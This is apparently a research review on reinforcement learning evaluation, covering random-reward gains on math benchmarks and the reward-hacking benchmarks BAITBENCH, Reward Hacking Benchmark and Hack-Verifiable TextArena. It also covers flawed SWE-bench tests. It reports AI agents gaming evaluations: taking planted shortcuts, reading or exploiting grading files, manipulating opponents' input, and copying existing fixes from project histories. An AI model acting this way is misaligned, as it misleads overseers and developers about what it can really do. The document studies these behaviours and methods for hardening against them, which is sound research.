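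The clean set differs from MATH-500 in other ways, however. It contains only arithmetic, and the answers are often long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual correct-or-incorrect reward with a graded one:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 10 still earns about 0.5. The experiment therefore changed the type of problem and the form of the correct reward as well as the contamination. Results on new competition questions support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards raised scores on AIME 2024 by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, all rewards except correct ones changed scores by between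 −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

Memorised answers can't be the full explanation either. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar questions when the numbers, and therefore the answers, are changed. It may have memorised some of the solutions and also learned how to solve those types of question in code.

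*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. After training on wrong rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text became less so. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling the activity of certain neurons there. This is good evidence that the layers matter for the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from memory, because the study classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model had newly learned to solve would also meet this test.

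The researchers found a small gain on LiveMathBench, which came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute it to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Starting scores that were too low

The measured gain also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported starting scores well below those in the models' official releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. Causes of the low starting scores included unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and limits on answer length, as well as software that failed to recognise correct answers. Training can raise the score by overcoming such problems without making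 the model better at mathematics.

The gains that Shao and colleagues reported are smaller when measured from a higher starting score. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Relative to 64.4%, correct rewards add 14.1 points, wrong ones 9.1 and random ones 6.4, while format rewards leave the model 1.2 points lower.

Other evidence supports the view that Qwen's starting score is easy to raise. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's message, considerably lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that placeholder text unrelated to mathematics, used as a prompt, raised the model's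 MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did.

The corrected gains are still estimates. Some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, while the papers tested their trained models without any. Chandak and colleagues accept that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that training for better reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Better test settings might also raise the trained model's score. A sound correction requires testing the model before and after training under the same settings.

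Chandak and colleagues took some of their standardised scores from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that gains from reinforcement learning shrank on newer tests such as AIME 2025, and that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions, generalised better.

The ranking of the rewards also changed between reports. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of Shao's co-authors, reported gains of 19.8 points from format rewards and 15.8 from random rewards. The later paper reports 13.8 from format rewards and 21.4 from random rewards. Training length may partly explain the change, because random rewards take effect more slowly than the others.

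### Random rewards on new problems

In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper, giving clipping as the main explanation and warning that large gains on Qwen need not reflect better capabilities. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, compares clipping, contamination and model strength as explanations and describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

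New experiments suggest that contamination does not explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its pretraining. They tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of school exercises, which the model could not have memorised.

An early version, trained on 34 billion tokens, barely improved with either correct or random rewards. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. The next stage used more selective data, including material aimed at particular tasks. After 5 billion tokens of this data, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others did far worse.

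The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve versions from this later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Shao and colleagues' finding that OLMo does not benefit from random rewards may therefore depend on which version they used.

Mao and colleagues then trained two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. One came from the end of the main stage and the other from just after it.

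| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this difference by itself, because both versions learned from the same accidentally rewarded mistakes.

Another test replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the successful runs may mainly have learned to follow the instruction and present an answer properly. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement could be superficial in this way. This explanation would fit both the evidence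 about weak starting scores and the habits that Shao and colleagues observed.

### A random-reward control

Researchers choose the starting model before they compare training methods, along with the questions, the prompt and the checker, and it can affect the result just as much. For these comparisons, it therefore belongs with the other choices as part of the environment's design, although strictly speaking it is the initial policy. A model's starting score does not show how it will respond to training. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo that both scored 3.5% before training. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

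Shao and colleagues recommend random and format rewards as baselines, much as Li and colleagues recommended wrong rewards for offline methods. On MATH-500, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, nearly all of the reliable gain required correct rewards, so those problems are a much better test of whether a method uses correct rewards.

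New methods can look less effective when compared with random rewards. One-shot reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a single question with its correct answer, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. That is 4.6 points more than random rewards added. Shao and colleagues tested this method and another that rewards majority answers on their ten models. Both methods consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others.

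Correct and random rewards can improve a model in different ways, so correct rewards may have taught the model more mathematics than the 7.7-point difference accounts for. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use code almost all the time, whereas with correct rewards its use of code rose at first and then fell as its answers in words became more accurate. The random-reward control measures how high the model can score when training gives it no information about which answers are right.

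A single control run would be unreliable, since the gains in Mao and colleagues' eight runs ranged from almost none to more than 60 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the control is supposed to exclude. It is fairer to compare the method under test with the average of several control runs that use the same prompt and the same amount of training.

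## Language-model agents in artificial and real-world tasks

The random-reward results came from models that answer one question at a time. Language models also work as agents, which run commands, edit files and read the results until they end the task. Researchers test these agents on both invented tasks and real ones, such as bugs that programmers once had to fix. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of task to compare how well different methods find loopholes in written rules, and the methods ranked differently on the invented tasks than on the real ones.

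### Historical and fictional rules

The test, called SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings, each with a set of rules, a role to play and a score to maximise. They fall into three groups:

- **Historical (32 settings):** real regulations with loopholes that institutions later closed. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key.
- **Synthetic (20):** new rules that a language model wrote around a planted loophole and that people then refined.
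- **Fictional (20):** the Synthetic settings moved to invented worlds, with the structure of the rules and the loopholes unchanged.

The model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from fixed instructions and calculates a score. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the software adds a rule that closes it, and later plans that break this rule score nothing.

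Four methods could each generate the same number of plans. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights with a variant of GRPO. Best-of-N generated all its plans in one batch from the untrained model, without access to the added rules. IterPrompt gave the untrained model the growing list of rules, and EvoPrompt used a language model to combine and alter earlier candidates.

The main measure is recall, the share of known loopholes that a method finds. If the answer key for a setting has ten amendments and a method's plans exploit weaknesses that six of them close, recall is 60%. A judge model classifies matches. In a check of 100 pairs, all from the Historical settings, it agreed with human reviewers on 93.

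| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-N | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Reinforcement learning leads best-of-N by 7.5 points on the historical rules and trails it by 8.5 on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that once a method finds the planted loophole in a fictional setting, there is little left to find. Real regulations have several weaknesses that interact, so a method gains more by adapting after each one closes.

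This explanation does not fit the Synthetic settings, which contain the same planted loopholes as the Fictional ones, yet reinforcement learning leads best-of-N there by 7.8 points. Reinforcement learning's recall hardly differs between the two groups, while best-of-N's is 16 points higher on the Fictional settings. The reversal therefore depends on the fictional wording as well as the planted loopholes. The untrained model may write more cautious plans when rules look real, but it almost never refused outright under best-of-N, so refusals cannot explain the reversal. The samples are also small. With 20 settings, 8.5 points is equivalent to finding every known loophole in fewer than two more settings.

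Recall also doesn't count loopholes missing from the answer key. About a third of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning found in the Fictional settings matched no planted loophole, compared with 13% in the Historical ones. Some of these unmatched strategies may be real discoveries, though the judge rated the Fictional strategies much less feasible on average.

Another experiment suggests that the fictional rules are a poor training environment. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the Historical settings and tested saved versions of it on the other two groups. The best version scored more than 15 points higher than models trained with reinforcement learning directly on those groups, which would also put it ahead of best-of-N on the fictional rules. The margin is large, although selecting the best version inflates it.

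Liu and colleagues took the loopholes in the historical rules from news reports, forums and policy documents, so some of them may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. All four methods start from the same model, so memory alone cannot explain why one scores higher, but training can bring out knowledge from pretraining, as it seems to have done on MATH-500. A run with random rewards would help to show how much of the higher score comes from this.

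### Shortcuts planted in data

Other researchers have built environments to measure how often agents hack when they could do a task honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests seven agents on prediction problems with artificial data. The agent edits a program to improve its score on a public test set, and the researchers then check the program on a hidden one. Each problem contains a shortcut that raises only the public score.

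In one task, the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ holds their weights, and $b_e$ is an offset shared by all samples from the same source $e$, such as one device. An agent can learn the weights and apply them to any device. It can also average the training values for each device, which reveals the offset. This works on the public test, where the same devices appear again, but not on the hidden test, which has only new ones. A second task puts near-copies of the training samples in the public test. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest program can expect to beat 50%.

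Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as hacking. The rate was 82.5% with shared devices, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

These figures use a broad definition of hacking, since the judges' instructions include shortcuts that an agent reaches through ordinary optimisation. Averaging a device's past readings is a sensible way to predict its next one, and the standard instructions did not forbid it. Half of the runs included an extra rule warning agents about overlap and duplicates. Hacking was still common in those runs, at 54.0% compared with 60.2% without the rule, and misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for it.

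The extra rule also changed which agents looked worse. GPT-5.4 hacked more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the rule (62.2% against 51.1%) but less often with it (37.8% against 59.4%). Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall rate, 20.8%, largely because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

### Hacking and hardening in multi-step work

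Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and making a program faster. Thaman planted no exploits but followed the common practice of keeping grading scripts and related files where the agent can read them. However, the tasks are not a neutral sample of work, because Thaman describes them as designed to elicit hacking under pressure.

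The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly on examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The large gap links reinforcement learning to exploits, but Thaman does not present it as a clean test, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning does not always lead to exploits in these tasks, since the two Claude models with a rate of zero were also trained partly with it.

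The smallest rates deserve little weight. Each model attempted ten instances of each six-step task family and 35 chains of tasks, so a single exploit in one family should produce a rate above 1%. The rates of 0.4% to 0.8% the paper gives for V3 on each family therefore cannot come from simply counting exploits.

Thaman then hardened the environment, which means changing it so that exploits are harder to carry out. The changes included

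- varying the intermediate results at random,
- checking each step of the work,
- protecting the grading files and enforcing strict output formats,
- and limiting which files the agent could read.

Hardening reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The 13 published exploit rates average 4.6%, below the 6.5% starting rate, so the hardening test probably used a different mix of tasks. Of the individual measures, protecting the grading files and formats helped most, followed by limiting file access.

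Hardening is simple when an exploit depends on a file the designer can remove, but more difficult with written rules. Liu and colleagues extended training on five historical settings to 100 rounds, adding a rule whenever the model found a loophole, and the model kept finding more. Many of the added rules blocked the wording of a strategy but left the underlying weakness in place.

### Whether planted shortcuts are bait

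Planting shortcuts in a task can show which agents take them, but not how common cheating is in general. Prasad and colleagues first tested agents on an open-ended research task, improving the training of a small language model, and saw no clear cheating, even when they put the agents under pressure. They then chose smaller problems, partly because open-ended work gives an agent endless legitimate changes to try and so fewer reasons to cheat. They call their rate a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available. It is not a lower bound for research in general, because they had passed over a task where they saw no clear cheating.

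*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in existing games. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a small simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Depending on the game, the agent can find the solution in a file, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's instructions or add text to what its opponent sees. The benchmark automatically records when the agent uses an exploit, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

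The average hack rate across 12 models was 17.2%. By type of exploit, it ranged from 3.8% for altering the opponent's input to 34.8% for using a bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less often than any other model but altered its opponent's input far more often. Four models appear in both this benchmark and BAITBENCH.

| Model | BAITBENCH | Hack-Verifiable TextArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
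| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 hacked more than three times as often as Kimi K2.5 in one benchmark and half as often in the other. The benchmarks count hacks differently, so only the models' order within each one can be compared. A developer choosing the more trustworthy of the two would pick Kimi K2.5 based on the first benchmark and Sonnet 4.6 based on the second.

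The overall rate of hacking in the games depends partly on where the designers put the files, since models hacked less when the exploit was harder to reach. The leaderboard's instructions also do not forbid opening files, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open one out of curiosity. However, curiosity does not easily explain why most models hacked more when the same game became harder. Agents that had hacked once also nearly always did so again in later games of the same series. Thaman found the same effect of difficulty in tasks without planted exploits, where all 13 models hacked more often on harder versions.

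Planted shortcuts are therefore better for finding out what makes hacking more or less common than for estimating how common it is in ordinary work. Their advantage is that the designer knows what to look for. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models could spot hacks in 517 artificial records of coding work. The best model reached a detection score of 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it was given one at a time. Researchers who rely on such models to find hacks that nobody planted could miss many.

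### How SWE-bench turns maintainers' tests into a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. Each task starts with an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature that the project's maintainers have since dealt with. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests from the project:

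- tests that failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it,
- and tests that passed both before and after, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The agent cannot see the tests used to grade its patch, and it solves a task only if the patch passes all of them. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The same kind of result can also serve as the reward in training, so a faulty test can affect what a model learns as well as its score.

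SWE-bench repurposes material that, like the Atari games, originated independently of the benchmark. But programmers wrote each test to check a particular change they could already see, not to judge every possible solution to the issue.

A benchmark's tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks with the second problem. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In the other, the maintainers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three even though the agent sees only one.

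Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database tool that must convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without making the conversion.

### Tests that reject correct work

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on this set. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not mention. The remaining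 faulty tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 if all the others are sound. It cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with faulty tests. Even 16.4% is well above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. If no agent could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so further gains would have been hard to interpret.

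Some models seem to have passed flawed tasks because they had memorised the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, and linked the setting to a later release of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A stricter test can therefore favour a model that has memorised the maintainers' solution over one that finds its own.

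A smaller check suggests that tests do not often reject good patches. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch on only one issue. Unlike OpenAI, METR did not concentrate on the hardest tasks. Its maintainers also rejected some patches for their style, so the check could miss working patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

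### Tests that accept wrong work

OpenAI's audit of Verified covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. To find tests that are too weak, researchers have to examine patches that passed. Yu and colleagues did this by having a language model write new tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for parts of the relevant code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch any that still passed.

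The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) from the top 30 agents on Verified. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The table shows the five agents that had led the original ranking.

| Agent | Original score | Score with new tests | Change of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
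| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

The new tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some added tests required the same behaviour as the maintainers' own patch, and they corrected these tests before calculating the results above. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the new tests reject, which is still unknown. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a more cautious result of 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%) and an average drop of 11.2 points.

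Earlier audits found fewer incorrect patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches on Verified were incorrect. The extra tests from *UTBoost* (2025) rejected about 1% of the patches that Yu and colleagues examined. The estimated share of incorrect patches depends heavily on how hard the auditors look for errors.

The changes in rank are weaker evidence than the lower scores. UTBoost's tests lowered the average score by only 0.7 points but changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, because so many had nearly the same score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries on Verified and found that the results could not reliably separate any pair. The top agent's fall to fifth place may therefore be partly due to chance. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, 0.82 across all 30 agents, is more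 informative. It shows that the new tests moved some agents a long way but left much of the overall order in place.

A patch can also work and still be unacceptable to its project's maintainers. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

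Apparent progress also depended on the measure. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the gain came from patches that worked but were badly written. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after criticism.

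### Looking up the fix

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, new tests by Yu and colleagues lowered scores by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1%). The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 8% of all tasks by the first count and 14% by the second. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, but a model can also pass a broken task by finding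 the original fix.

Naman Jain of Cursor, a coding-tools company, examined how agents reached their solutions on Pro. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the agent had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web instead of working it out. Jain then closed off the history and restricted internet access.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
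| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The models ranked in the same order, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 19. Opus could evidently solve many of the tasks without looking up the fix, since its score would have fallen to about 32% if it had lost every success that involved retrieval. Some of the remaining successes may still depend on fixes it remembers from pretraining, which restricting access cannot prevent.

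Other evaluators have found the same problem. The US standards agency NIST reports that agents working on Verified found information in the projects' records about later versions of the code. It also cites tests by Scale AI in which blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

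Hardening had a very different effect here than in Thaman's benchmark, where success rates hardly changed. Thaman's agents exploited the environment in only 6.5% of runs, and the grader checked their results separately, so removing the exploits could not lower the success rate much. On Pro, copying the existing fix produces a patch that passes the tests, and most of Opus's successes involved such copying. Restricting access also makes the task less realistic, because programmers normally search the web and read a project's history. The restriction is necessary because the benchmark uses old problems with published fixes, which a programmer working on a new problem would not have.

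OpenAI now asks for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, which is nearly the opposite of Bellemare and colleagues' case for Atari. These programmers could make each task's description match its tests and keep the answers private until agents had attempted the tasks. But their choices about which kinds of work to include and how much detail to give could favour some agents over others. OpenAI's own example, GDPval, uses private tasks written by professionals and has trained reviewers grade the results. This avoids relying on tests written for another purpose, but human grading makes each evaluation slow and expensive, as it does in BASALT.
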